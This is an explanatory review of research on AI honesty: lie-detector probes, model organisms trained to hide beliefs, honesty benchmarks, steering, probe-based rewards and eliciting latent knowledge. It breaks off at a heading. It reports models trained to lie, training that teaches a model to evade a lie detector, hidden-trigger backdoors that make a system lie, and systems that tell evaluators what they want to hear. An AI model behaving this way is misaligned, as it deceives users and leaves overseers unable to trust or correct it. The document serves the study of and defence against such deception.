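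Von Klinski and colleagues counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted the model's consistent answers as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. This use of the word is debatable, since a user who asks for a flat-earther's opinion is not deceived when she gets one. They chose it because a reader may come across the same false claim regardless of why the model made it.

They tested eight probes from earlier work. Most did well when each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, but in that setup a probe could succeed just by detecting the persona prompt. So the researchers also placed both the true and the false answer after the same persona prompt. In further tests, the false answer was either the more likely one or the one that followed instructions. For example, one prompt asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the false answer, "[11]", followed this instruction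 while the true answer, "(13)", did not.

The table gives the AUROC for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B, with the researchers' own new probe in the last row.

| What the probe learned from | Answers with their own prompts | Same persona prompt | False answer more likely | False answer obedient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements outside a chat | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
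| Role-played reasons to be honest or deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Statements in a chat, some with orders to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Seven of the eight earlier probes scored below 0.5 on the obedience test, so they tended to rate the obedient falsehood as more truthful than the disobedient truth. The exception, built from the question "Are you being deceptive?", scored 0.96 on that test but only 0.20 on the ordinary persona answers. These probes could easily fail with the museum's chatbot. If its operator had ordered it to give the wrong hours, a probe that had learned to treat obedience as honesty would not flag the lie.

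The new probe's perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising, because its training included orders to give wrong answers. Its results with personas are better evidence, because its training included no personas. It scored at least 0.90 on the persona answers in all three models. But the researchers expect other misleading properties to remain. On one of the models, Google's Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the likelihood, obedience and persona-belief tests, but scored 0.17 when both answers followed the same persona prompt. The study also covers only single questions to models with at most 70 billion parameters.

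### Models trained to keep a secret

A prompt that tells a model to lie may leave traces that a probe can recognise, but a model that learned to lie during training needs no such prompt. Cooney and colleagues compared the two situations using *model organisms*, which are models that researchers deliberately train to behave badly so that the behaviour can be studied.

A model trained to say that the sky is green may still believe that it is blue, in which case it is lying. But it may instead have come to believe that the sky is green, or have learned to say so by reflex, without believing either. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of existing model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs that their supposed lies contradicted. Tests on such models can make a lie detector look worse than it is, because the detector may be right not to flag a statement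 the model believes.

They therefore trained 13 new models whose beliefs appear in their chains of thought. One has learned that the user is female but must not admit it. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine form, *je suis allée*. When asked whether it believes the user is male or female, it reasons that it knows but should deny knowing, then answers that it has no information. On new tasks where the user's gender was relevant, models of this type based on Qwen 3.6 27B acted on the hidden belief in 78 per cent of cases.

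Cooney and colleagues then tested several detectors on these models and on models that a prompt had told to lie. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared, so that 0.5 is chance. The medians were:

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on instructions to be honest or deceptive | 0.85 | 0.52 |
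| Probe on the model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Another AI model, which read the chains of thought, scored 0.82 on the trained lies. The comparison favours this model, because Cooney and colleagues had selected lies whose hidden belief was visible in the reasoning. The probe in the first row still tended to rank trained lies above honest replies, with an AUROC of 0.75, but it scored 0.52 because a threshold set on harmless replies no longer separated them.

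All the detectors were better at detecting prompted lies when the model under test was more capable, across 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters. It isn't known whether this also holds for trained lies. Cooney and colleagues conclude that detectors may be useful alongside other auditing tools, but can't yet support a claim such as "this model does not have that goal" with high confidence. Researchers also face a circularity in testing detectors, because they can't prove that a model organism is lying until they have established what it believes, which is most of what a lie detector is for. They can therefore test detectors only on lies that some other method can already expose.

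Four months later, a more complex probe did much better. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain statements that the model had reason to believe were false. Most of these statements contradict something earlier in the conversation, so the researchers could label them without checking what a particular model believed. In many transcripts, the assistant answers a question and then a follow-up such as "Did you answer accurately?", each either truthfully or falsely. A probe therefore can't succeed by learning that "yes" is honest or that a lie always follows a lie.

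Their strongest type of probe is a small neural network that combines activations from six layers and many tokens. They tested it on two model organisms that both denied having the same hidden goal. Only one had the goal, so only its denials were lies. With the chains of thought removed, the probe had an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold set beforehand, it caught 94 per cent of the lies and flagged 3 per cent of the honest denials.

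This result is strong evidence that the models' activations contained the information that simpler probes had missed. Hollinsworth and colleagues obtained it in the setting where Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective. But researchers had put the goals into these models by further training, and such goals may leave clearer traces than a goal that developed unintentionally. If one denial in 100 were a lie, the probe would also raise about three false alarms for every lie it caught.

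### When a lie and an honest reply use the same words

*Liars' Bench*, a dataset that Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025, contains another case where the text doesn't show whether the model is lying. A user asks a hazardous question, and the model says that it doesn't know the answer. This is a lie if the model does know, which separate tests can establish. In *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues found 190 replies by Llama 3.3 70B that read exactly "I do not know the answer." Of these, 78 were lies and 112 were honest.

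A detector could get an AUROC of 0.916 across all of Llama's replies to these hazardous questions, both denials and other replies, just by checking whether each reply denied knowledge, without using activations. A probe with a similar score may therefore have learned nothing about lying. Al Zami and colleagues had built one kind of probe by subtracting the average activations of honest role-played characters from those of deceptive ones. When lies and honest denials used the same words, the main probes of this kind did no better on Llama than random directions could.

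They then tried to detect whether the model knew the answer. They had the AI model Claude Opus write 60 questions that a model of this size can answer and 60 that nobody can, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They inserted the same denial as the model's reply to every question, averaged the activations for each set, and subtracted the unanswerable average from the answerable one. Since the replies were identical, the result could not depend on their wording, though the two sets of questions differed in subject and style.

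This probe separated lies from identically worded honest denials clearly on two of the four models, narrowly on a third, and not at all on the fourth. It detects signs of knowledge rather than dishonesty itself, and those signs reveal a lie when the model has just denied having that knowledge. It wouldn't help detect lies by the museum's chatbot, which would show signs of knowledge whether it lied or told the truth.

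Al Zami and colleagues compared six lie detectors. At thresholds that flagged 1 per cent of a dataset's honest answers, none of them caught even half of the lies on any model.

### What access would an auditor need?

An outside auditor can use a probe only if the company lets her see some of the model's activations. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much this access helps. They trained probes on *Liars' Bench* transcripts from four models, some of which had been prompted to deceive users about simple facts. They varied the number of layers each probe could read, the number of transcripts it learned from and its size.

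The text alone gave an AUROC between 0.78 and 0.91, depending on the model. Access to the layer nearest the output added 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With that one layer, 100 transcripts gave an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.90 for 3,000 transcripts using the text alone. A company reluctant to hand over its weights could therefore give an auditor most of the benefit by sharing only that layer's activations, at least for this kind of lie.

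The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they had not been trained on. With full access and as much data as possible, their average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When a model deliberately chose a wrong answer to a hazardous question, the probes for Llama and Mistral were close to chance. More training data usually made performance on new kinds slightly worse, perhaps because the probes became more specialised. Goyal and colleagues suspect the probes had partly learned to recognise the effects of a prompt asking for lies. The 0.67 is more relevant to an auditor looking for a kind of deception nobody has seen before, because she can't collect examples of it in advance.

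### Measuring honesty apart from accuracy

Researchers can also study honesty without reading activations. In 2025, Richard Ren and colleagues published *MASK*, a benchmark that measures a model's honesty separately from its accuracy. The model answers each question in neutral conditions, to establish what it believes, and then again in a situation that gives it a reason to say something else. It might have to write publicity for a company whose product it has just described as unsafe. *MASK* counts a reply as dishonest if it contradicts the model's belief, and measures accuracy by comparing the belief with the facts. A model that gives the same wrong answer both times is therefore inaccurate but honest. Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

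This method assumes that pressure changes what a model says but not what it believes. Cooney and colleagues caution that some prompts, particularly those involving role-play, may lead the model to sincerely adopt the false belief. The comparison would then class a mistake as a lie.

Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026), in *From Values to Benchmarks*, used "honesty" to mean something different. They evaluated more than 30 models in Dutch for the City of Amsterdam, whose staff wanted to know which were suitable for government work. They defined factuality as answering objective questions correctly, and honesty as admitting when the model cannot or should not answer. The honesty test has 530 prompts that call for such an admission, such as questions that contain a false premise or ask about an image the model can't see. The score is the share of prompts on which the model acknowledges the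 problem.

| Model | Factuality | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| Mistral Medium 2505 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.71 | 0.21 |

GPT-5 ranked first among the models on factuality and last on honesty. It acknowledged the problem in only about 14 per cent of the 530 prompts, whereas the older GPT-4o did so in 43 per cent. Samson and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained recent models to seem helpful, which would reward confident answers, but they didn't test this. They ran the models with extended reasoning switched off or at its minimum, so GPT-5 may do better in normal use.

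A low score on this test doesn't show that a model lies. Suppose a resident asks for the deadline of a subsidy that doesn't exist, and the model invents a date. The reply is dishonest in Amsterdam's terms. But if the model believed that the subsidy existed and the date was right, the reply was honest in the strict sense, and a lie detector shouldn't flag it. If the model knew that there was no such subsidy, the reply was a lie. To find out which is the case, researchers could ask the model separately whether the subsidy exists, as in *MASK*, or look in its activations for signs that it knew.

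## Can knowledge of a model's internals make it say fewer false things?

Even if a probe shows that the model's activations encoded that the subsidy didn't exist, the resident still has an invented deadline and needs a different answer. Developers can try to change a model's output while it runs by altering its activations. They can also train the model beforehand, using rewards based on signals read from its activations.

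### Steering towards the truth

To steer a model towards the truth, a developer adds a multiple of a "truth direction" $v$ to its activations $h$ at some layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering. In the earlier example with two activations, where lies scored 6.4 on average and honest replies 1.4, the truth direction is (−0.6, −0.8). Steering with $\alpha = 3$ moves a reply's activations from (3, 4) to (1.2, 1.6), which lowers its score from 5.0 to 2.0.

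The score always falls by exactly $\alpha$, because $v$ has length 1, but the answer changes only if later layers use that direction when they compute the next word. If the direction tracks something that is only correlated with truth, such as cautious wording, the model may become more cautious without becoming more accurate. Steering also can't supply missing knowledge. If a novelist's familiar name has suppressed a model's refusal, steering may restore the refusal, but it can't provide the title of the novelist's third book.

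Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tried steering on LLaMA-7B, an early open-weight model from Meta. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tempt people and models to repeat common misconceptions. The attention part of each layer consists of several units, called heads, that work in parallel. Their method had four steps:

1. Train a probe on each head to tell true answers from false ones. The best was right 83.3 per cent of the time.
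2. Choose the 48 heads with the most accurate probes.
3. For each of these heads, subtract the average activations for false answers from the average for true ones. This gives the head's truth direction.
4. Add 15 standard deviations of movement in that direction whenever the model computes a new token.

Li and colleagues multiplied the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so that a model could not score well by declining every question. Steering raised this combined score from 30.5 to 43.5 per cent. Steering along random directions hardly changed it, so the choice of direction mattered. For Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, steering raised the score from 32.5 to 65.1 per cent.

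Stronger steering made the model decline to answer more often. In Vicuna, another version of the model, the share of truthful answers rose from 55.6 to 88.6 per cent, but the combined score for truthfulness and informativeness rose only from 51.5 to 74.0. This implies that the share of informative answers fell from about 93 to 84 per cent. A narrow standard of truthfulness allows for fewer informative answers, but users may not welcome them.

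Li and colleagues also applied the directions learned from TruthfulQA to three other sets of questions. LLaMA's accuracy rose by 1.5 points on one and by between 4 and 5 points on the other two. The directions therefore helped on new questions, but much less than they had helped Alpaca on TruthfulQA.

### Do prompts and fine-tuning work better?

Anyone can write a prompt, and even in 2023 prompting did better than steering. When Li and colleagues put sample questions with truthful answers in LLaMA's prompt, its combined score was 49.5 per cent. It scored 43.5 when they used steering instead, and 36.1 with fine-tuning (further training on the same kind of examples). Adding steering to the prompt raised the score slightly, to 51.4.

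Later comparisons have mostly agreed. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested Claude models in five settings where they make statements they appear to know are false. On average, they were honest 27 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning on honest replies to unrelated prompts that encourage deception raised this to 52 per cent, and adding an instruction to be honest raised it to 65 per cent. Steering helped less than the simpler methods. Wang and colleagues caution that steering might do better with more development, and that honesty may be harder to steer than other concepts.

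Three of their five settings used models that researchers had trained to lie or hide something. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied Alibaba's Qwen3 models, whose falsehoods arose in commercial development. These models often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, but they occasionally answer correctly, so they have at least some of the knowledge. On 90 questions about censored subjects, three remedies were more reliable than steering and the other methods: putting truthful examples in the prompt, fine-tuning for honesty, and having the model continue a plain text instead of replying as an assistant. Over ten replies to each question, one fine-tuned model revealed 73 per cent of the facts the researchers sought, up from 26 per cent. None of the methods removed all the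 falsehoods.

The successful methods did not require understanding how the models censor themselves. Casademunt and colleagues found that adding ordinary conversations on unrelated subjects to the prompt also helped, so the truthful examples may work partly by disrupting the censorship rather than by encouraging honesty.

Wu, Arora and colleagues' *AxBench* (2025) tests how well different methods can make two small Google models express a chosen concept. Prompting again came first, and fine-tuning second. *Sparse autoencoders* did badly. These are networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of features, only some of which are active at once. Jørgensen and Hansen's *Steering LLMs?* (2026) partly rebuts this result. It found that steering with these features came close to a standard form of fine-tuning when labelled examples were used to choose the features. Neither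 result concerns truthfulness directly, but both suggest that successful steering depends heavily on finding the right feature.

Steering methods have also improved. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (Góral, Winkels and Basart, 2025) spreads steering over many layers instead of one. With this method, six of seven models scored higher on the honesty benchmark *MASK* than with no steering or single-layer steering. The method in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) raised Llama-3-8B's combined score on TruthfulQA by about 17 per cent and kept more than 96 per cent of its answers informative, so a model can gain some truthfulness without becoming evasive.

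### Four attempts to correct medical triage

Falsehoods matter more in medicine than in a quiz about misconceptions, because a model that falsely reassures a patient who needs an ambulance puts her in danger. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether interpretability methods could correct such errors, using 400 patient cases that doctors had judged hazardous (144) or benign (256).

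Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B caught 65 of the 144 hazards and raised 40 false alarms. Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs, caught 51 and raised 78 false alarms. Steerling is partly readable by design because its computation passes through a layer of 33,732 named medical concepts, which people can inspect and adjust. It was less accurate here than Qwen, an ordinary model of similar size, but the two differ in too many ways to conclude that the concept layer caused the gap.

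Basu and colleagues tried four ways of correcting the missed hazards:

- In Steerling, they changed the values of the 20 concepts most closely associated with the type of hazard.
- In Qwen, they trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer and set its 20 most hazard-related features to the levels typical of detected hazards.
- They looked for the layer of Qwen where detected and missed hazards differed most in their early word predictions. There they added the difference between the average activations for the two groups, a method they call *activation patching*.
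- They trained probes on every layer of Qwen to separate hazardous from benign cases, and steered at the layer with the best probe, using the same kind of difference.

The last two interventions are almost identical because they add the same kind of vector at neighbouring layers (22 and 23). The table includes the controls, in which Basu and colleagues changed concepts or directions at random. The Steerling figures cover only cases written by doctors.

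| Intervention | Missed hazards fixed | Correct detections broken |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling, random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, activation patching at strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, steering at strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, steering at strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
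| Qwen, random direction at strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

Unexpectedly, Steerling's best result with hazard concepts came from switching them off, but this was no better than switching off random concepts. Almost all the concept values were close to zero, and the values of the selected hazard concepts hardly differed between detected and missed hazards. The concepts are readable, but the model apparently relied mostly on information that bypassed them. A readable layer gives people little control if the rest of the network can work without it.

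Intervening through the autoencoder changed none of the replies, even with random features or at double strength. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change. That is possible, but replacing a layer's activations with an imperfect copy would normally alter at least a few replies, so the intervention may not have worked as intended. They had also trained the autoencoder on only 62,662 sets of activations, all from these 400 cases.

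Strong steering worked best, raising the number of detected hazards from 65 to 80, but it still missed 64. This gain may be overstated, because Basu and colleagues appear to have calculated the steering direction from the same cases they tested it on. They don't report how many new false alarms there were among the benign cases, which pushing the model towards "hazard" could cause. They also didn't test a random direction at strength 10, though at strength 5 their direction did clearly better than a random one.

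### How much did Qwen know?

The best probe on Qwen had an AUROC of 98.2 per cent, while Qwen caught 45.1 per cent of the hazards. Basu and colleagues subtract the second figure from the first and describe the 53-point difference as a gap between what the model knows and what it does. Konrad and colleagues cite this gap as evidence that understanding a model may not translate into action.

But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because AUROC measures how well the probe ranks hazards above benign cases, while the share of hazards caught depends on how readily the model flags cases. A model that flagged every patient would catch all 144 hazards, but its AUROC would be 0.5. Accuracy is a fairer comparison. The probe was right in 96 per cent of all cases and Qwen in 70 per cent (281 of 400), a gap of 26 points.

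Some of the remaining gap comes from how Basu and colleagues scored the replies. They counted a hazard as detected only if the reply contained a listed phrase, such as "call your doctor". Because the prompt presented the message as shared by a care coordinator, Qwen's replies often advised contacting "the patient's healthcare provider", which wasn't on the list. A better list raised the share of hazards detected to 72.9 per cent and cut the misses from 79 to 39.

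This flaw may bias the steering results. Basu and colleagues argue that it doesn't, because it affects steered and unsteered replies alike. But they used the original list to decide which hazards counted as detected when they calculated the steering direction. The direction may therefore partly reflect how Qwen phrased its advice, and some of the 19 corrections may be changes of wording.

A further problem is where the cases came from. Doctors wrote 200 of them for the study, and the other 200 were real messages from patients' records:

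| Source | Hazardous | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Written by doctors | 132 | 68 |
| Real messages | 12 | 188 |

A classifier could do well by recognising the source. Suppose it gave every doctor-written case a high score and every real message a low one. Counting ties as half, its AUROC would be

$$\frac{132}{144}\cdot\frac{188}{256} + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{132}{144}\cdot\frac{68}{256} + \frac{12}{144}\cdot\frac{188}{256}\right) \approx 0.83$$

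It would also be right in 320 of the 400 cases, more than Qwen's 281, without any medical knowledge. Basu and colleagues trained and tested their probes on both sources together and reported no separate AUROC for either, so they did not control for this.

Still, the source of the cases can't explain the whole result. Pairing each of the 144 hazards with each of the 256 benign cases gives 36,864 pairs, and the probe's AUROC of 98.2 per cent means it put about 660 of them in the wrong order. Doctors wrote both cases in 8,976 of the pairs. Even if all the mistakes were among these, the probe would have ordered about 93 per cent of them correctly, so it must have separated hazardous from benign cases quite well among those written by doctors. A clinic would most need to know the figure for real messages, since those are what it would receive. There are only 2,256 pairs of real messages, so the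 same calculation shows only that the probe ordered at least about 71 per cent of them correctly.

Even if the probe separated hazardous cases from the others well within each source, that wouldn't show that Qwen had recognised the hazards. Probes on the earliest layer, where the network has done little with the text, had an AUROC of 0.96. Much of the probe's success may come from words that are common in hazardous cases, such as the names of particular drugs or symptoms. The probe also learned which patterns accompany a hazard from hundreds of labelled examples that Qwen didn't have. To check whether the probe detects more than vocabulary, researchers could train a simple classifier on the words alone, or train a probe on the doctors' cases and test it on the real messages.

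Basu and colleagues also propose using a probe as an independent monitor that refers doubtful cases to a person. The probe would have to work on real messages, but what it detects in Qwen wouldn't have to count as knowledge. This would probably help patients more than steering would, although the model would keep making the same mistakes.

### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

Training might work where steering fails, because it can change the weights throughout a network instead of pushing its activations in one direction. In Prasad, Watts and colleagues' *Features as Rewards* (2026), researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire used probes to train Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open-weight model from Google, to invent fewer facts. Checking every claim in a long answer is expensive, so they trained probes to imitate a more expensive checker, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. The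 method has four stages:

1. **Find doubtful claims.** Gemma writes a long answer to a question about law, biology, history or another field. One probe marks each factual claim, and another estimates the probability that Gemma invented it.
2. **Ask for a second look.** If that probability is high enough, a separate prompt asks Gemma to keep the claim, retract it or correct it.
3. **Score the response.** One probe estimates whether a retraction deals with the error, and another does the same for corrections. A correction has to replace the false claim with a true one, so it is harder to get right.
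4. **Update the model.** Reinforcement learning makes responses with high rewards more likely.

The reward in the third stage is a product:

$$\text{reward} = \text{legibility} \times \text{relevance} \times \text{probe score}$$

The original Gemma rates legibility and relevance by reading the response. If a response scores 0.9 on the probe but has a legibility of only 0.1, its reward can't exceed 0.09. Prasad and colleagues also adjusted the rewards to aim for about 60 corrections for every 40 retractions, so that the model would not retract everything.

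The complete system reduced invented claims by 58 per cent. Of every 100 that the original model would have made, training alone removed 10. Inserting retractions and corrections into the answer as Gemma wrote it prevented another 35, because it made the rest of the answer more careful. The system retracted or corrected a further 13, leaving 42. To achieve this result, it generated 32 responses to each doubtful claim and used the probes to help choose the best.

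Most of the improvement depends on running the probes while people use the model. Without them, the trained model invented only 10 per cent fewer facts. The untrained model invented about 31 per cent fewer when the probes flagged its claims and the system inserted text reconsidering them. Knowledge of the model's internals helped mainly by identifying when the system should prompt Gemma to reconsider.

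The probes also caught only 56 per cent of the trained model's invented claims. Of those, Gemma corrected 22 per cent and properly retracted 36 per cent, but handled the other 42 per cent badly.

Prasad and colleagues checked whether the model had become less useful. The trained model averaged 63.4 claims per answer and the original 63.6, so it did not invent fewer facts just by making fewer claims. With corrections inserted, the average fell to 59.1, about 7 per cent fewer, so making fewer claims explains a little of the full result. Scores on ten standard benchmarks stayed about the same; the largest fall was two points, on a test of general knowledge. Gemini compared 1,000 pairs of answers without being told which model had written them, and preferred the trained model's answer in 50.9 per cent of pairs.

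Errors by Gemini are harder to rule out because it both produced the labels for the probes and judged the final answers. If it wrongly marks certain true claims as false, the probes will learn this mistake, the training will reward Gemma for retracting those claims, and the evaluation will count the retractions as improvements. Prasad and colleagues audited some of the labels by hand, which reduces this risk. A random sample of answers checked by people who had no part in the training would give stronger evidence.

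The method makes supervision much cheaper. Calculating rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini check each response. Developers could afford to reward truthfulness on many more answers, as long as the probes remain accurate on subjects without labeled data.

### Keeping the detector honest

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) reports that training a model against a lie detector can teach it to get past the detector rather than to be honest. A developer therefore can't treat a high score on that detector as proof that the training worked.

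*Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), FAR.AI's summary of the same research, describes honesty as more likely when the detector catches a high share of lies and training keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

Prasad and colleagues used a different safeguard, in which their reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the trained model's responses. Training could not alter that copy, so the trained model could affect its reward only through what it wrote. Its responses also had to be legible and relevant, which further limited how it could influence the reward. They found no sign that the model had learned to get around the probes, but they say longer training might change this.

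Developers can also keep some detectors out of training and use them only for evaluation. Prasad and colleagues came close to this, because the probes that flag doubtful claims were not part of the reward. If a model improves on the detector used in training but not on the one held back, the developer has reason to suspect a problem. This comparison is more informative when the two detectors learned from different data or rely on different kinds of evidence, since similar detectors are likely to miss the same errors.

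A held-back detector also becomes less useful with repeated use. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one that scores best on the detector. She never used the detector as a reward, but she has still selected for good scores, including those that result from the detector's mistakes. She can reduce this problem by saving at least one detector for a single final check, and by having people verify a sample of the model's claims without relying on its activations.

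## Can understanding the mechanism guarantee truthfulness in situations never tested?

Developers who save a detector for a final check learn only about the answers they run it on, and users will ask other questions. If a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible prompts of just ten tokens. Most are gibberish, but the sensible ones far outnumber any set of tests, and a real conversation can run to thousands of tokens. If $n$ random checks find no errors, developers can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about $3/n$, but only for questions like those they sampled.

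Even a robustly truthful system may occasionally state a negligent falsehood. For high-stakes uses, Evans and colleagues would also value a guarantee that a system stays truthful in the worst case. Worst-case truthfulness is easier to guarantee for a system that answers only a fixed set of questions. A broader system could decline to answer whenever it detects a distribution shift, but it would have to recognise every shift without refusing many ordinary questions.

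The worst case may also be deliberate. Evans and colleagues describe a developer who builds a system that appears robustly truthful but lies under a special condition, such as when deception would greatly benefit the developer. They compare this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleaner during official tests than on the road. If the condition were a particular 12-digit number in the prompt, an examiner trying a million numbers a day would need more than 2,700 years to try them all. The system could also stick to its lie under questioning, so asking for a correction wouldn't help. Researchers have built models with hidden triggers to test whether safety methods can find them, according to *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants.

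Developers can target their search for failures instead of sampling at random. In *adversarial training*, people or other AI systems look for scenarios likely to make a system state falsehoods, including cases where it mistakenly treats its statement as truthful. Developers then train the system on those scenarios. This removes some failures, but others may remain even when the search finds no more.

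### Checking the mechanism instead of the claims

Understanding a system's mechanism gives developers a third kind of information, besides its training history and its behaviour in tests. For example, Gao and colleagues predicted from a circuit in their model that the model would close long nested lists incorrectly.

Showing that a system has no such failures takes much more understanding than finding one. Gao and colleagues found a fault in one circuit by understanding only that circuit, but to rule out every fault, they would have had to understand everything in the model that could affect its answer.

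That much understanding might also let developers trust claims they can't check themselves. Evans and colleagues compare this to verifying axioms instead of theorems. In mathematics, checking the axioms saves much work because a handful of them can support endless theorems. But this works only because the rules of inference are sound, meaning they never lead from true statements to a false one, and because every theorem follows from the axioms by those rules.

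Reasoning about most subjects isn't sound in this sense. A doctor who infers pneumonia from a cough, a fever and an X-ray will sometimes be wrong, even if the observations are correct and she reasons well. If an AI system reasoned as she does, someone who understood it perfectly could show that its conclusions were well supported, but not that they were all true. That might be enough to show that it states no negligent falsehoods. Nobody can check all the system's premises in advance, however, because it takes in new ones whenever it reads a web page or a patient's notes.

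A neural network may also reach its output by a route nobody has examined. This seems to have happened in Steerling, where most of the information bypassed the layer of readable medical concepts. For the comparison with axioms to hold, developers would have to show that nothing outside the part they understand can change the answer.

### The weather reporter

Developers could avoid much of this work if they could train a system to be honest. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu used the name *eliciting latent knowledge* for the problem of how to train an AI system to report what it knows, regardless of how training has shaped its internals. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) defined the problem mathematically and proved that one broad kind of training can't guarantee success.

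Their main example is a system that answers questions about the weather. It receives a question and a report of the temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The developers see the same report, so they can easily score an answer about the temperature. But if the question is whether the sun was shining, they have no measurement to compare the answer with. Sunshine is *latent* for them, but it affects the measurements, so the system may be able to infer it.

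Friedl and colleagues draw such situations as *causal influence diagrams*, in which arrows show what affects what. Arrows run from the sunshine to the measurements and from the measurements to the system's answer, but none runs from the sunshine to the score. A distribution shift changes the probabilities in part of the diagram. For example, reports might start coming from a hotter country, where temperatures average 20°C instead of 10°C, or the wind gauge might jam and always read zero. If the developers score answers about wind using a second weather station, a capable system that learned of the jam would stop repeating "no wind" and estimate the wind from the other measurements. A system is *robustly capable* if it adopts the best-scoring way of answering after every such shift.

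An answer is truthful if it matches the actual value of the thing asked about, $Y$. To define honesty, Friedl and colleagues use the probabilities $P_A$ that the system itself assigns, given what it observes, $x$. The answer $y$ is honest if no other value seems more likely to the system:

$$P_A(Y = y \mid x) \ge P_A(Y = \hat{y} \mid x) \quad \text{for every possible value } \hat{y}$$

This definition is looser than requiring a system to state only what it believes. If the system gives sunshine a probability of 40 per cent, cloud 35 and fog 25, "sunny" is an honest answer although it is probably false. Friedl and colleagues assume that the question asks for the system's best guess, and accept that other readings would need other definitions.

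### When the honest answers are the true ones

An honest best guess can be wrong because the available information is wrong or because the guesser has false beliefs about the world. Friedl and colleagues illustrate both cases with football referees. One referee relies on linesmen who are right 99 per cent of the time. When they are wrong and he follows them, he makes an honest mistake that no referee in his position could have avoided. Another referee has perfect linesmen but overrules a correct call because he thinks they have taken bribes. He is honest too, but his mistake comes from his false belief, since he had all the information he needed.

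The first theorem rules out both kinds of mistake. If a system's observations settle the answer, and the system is capable enough, then its honest answers about $Y$ are exactly its truthful ones. The proof relies on an earlier result by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt. Suppose that after any shift, a system's expected score is less than $\delta$ below the best possible. Under certain conditions, the probabilities it assigns must then be close to the true ones, with an error of at most some constant $c$ times $\delta$. If the observations settle the answer, the right answer $y^*$ has a true probability of 1, so

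$$P_A(Y = y^* \mid x) \ge 1 - c\,\delta$$

Once $c\,\delta$ is below one half, the system assigns the right answer a higher probability than any other, so its best guess is correct. Evans and colleagues would call the system undeluded about this question.

The theorem applies only when the observations leave no doubt about the answer. Temperature, rainfall and wind speed seldom settle whether the sun was shining, so the theorem usually won't apply to that question in the weather example. It fits cases like code better, because the program itself determines whether it works, even when a person would struggle to tell.

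### Learning what the evaluator would say

If an evaluator that never errs rewards a system for true answers, the system scores best by always giving its best guess, so rewarding truth encourages honesty. But developers' actual evaluators, human or automatic, have to guess at whatever they can't observe.

Suppose the evaluator assumes that it was sunny whenever the temperature was above 20°C, but the system has other evidence that some warm days were cloudy. An honest system would lose points on those days, while a system that predicted the evaluator's opinion would get full marks. Friedl and colleagues call a system that does this an *evaluation simulator*. They prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, every robustly capable system will be an evaluation simulator. Unpredictable mistakes, such as occasionally pressing the wrong key,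 do less harm, because the truth may still be the system's best guess about what the evaluator will say.

Now suppose that every warm day in the training data was sunny. The evaluator makes no mistakes, so the honest system and the simulator give the same answers and get the same scores. The developers then deploy the system somewhere warm and cloudy, where the honest system answers "cloudy" and the simulator answers "sunny". The developers could not have told from behaviour in training which system they had. The main theorem generalises this. If the evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong in some other conditions, a training method that does not distinguish between systems with equal training scores may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system.

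Friedl and colleagues give a similar example with code. A human engineer correctly labels simple programs as working or faulty, and a model learns to predict the labels. Someone then gives the model a program with a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice. The model may label the program faulty, or it may label it working, as the engineer would have. Its perfect training record is compatible with both.

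### How strong is the impossibility result?

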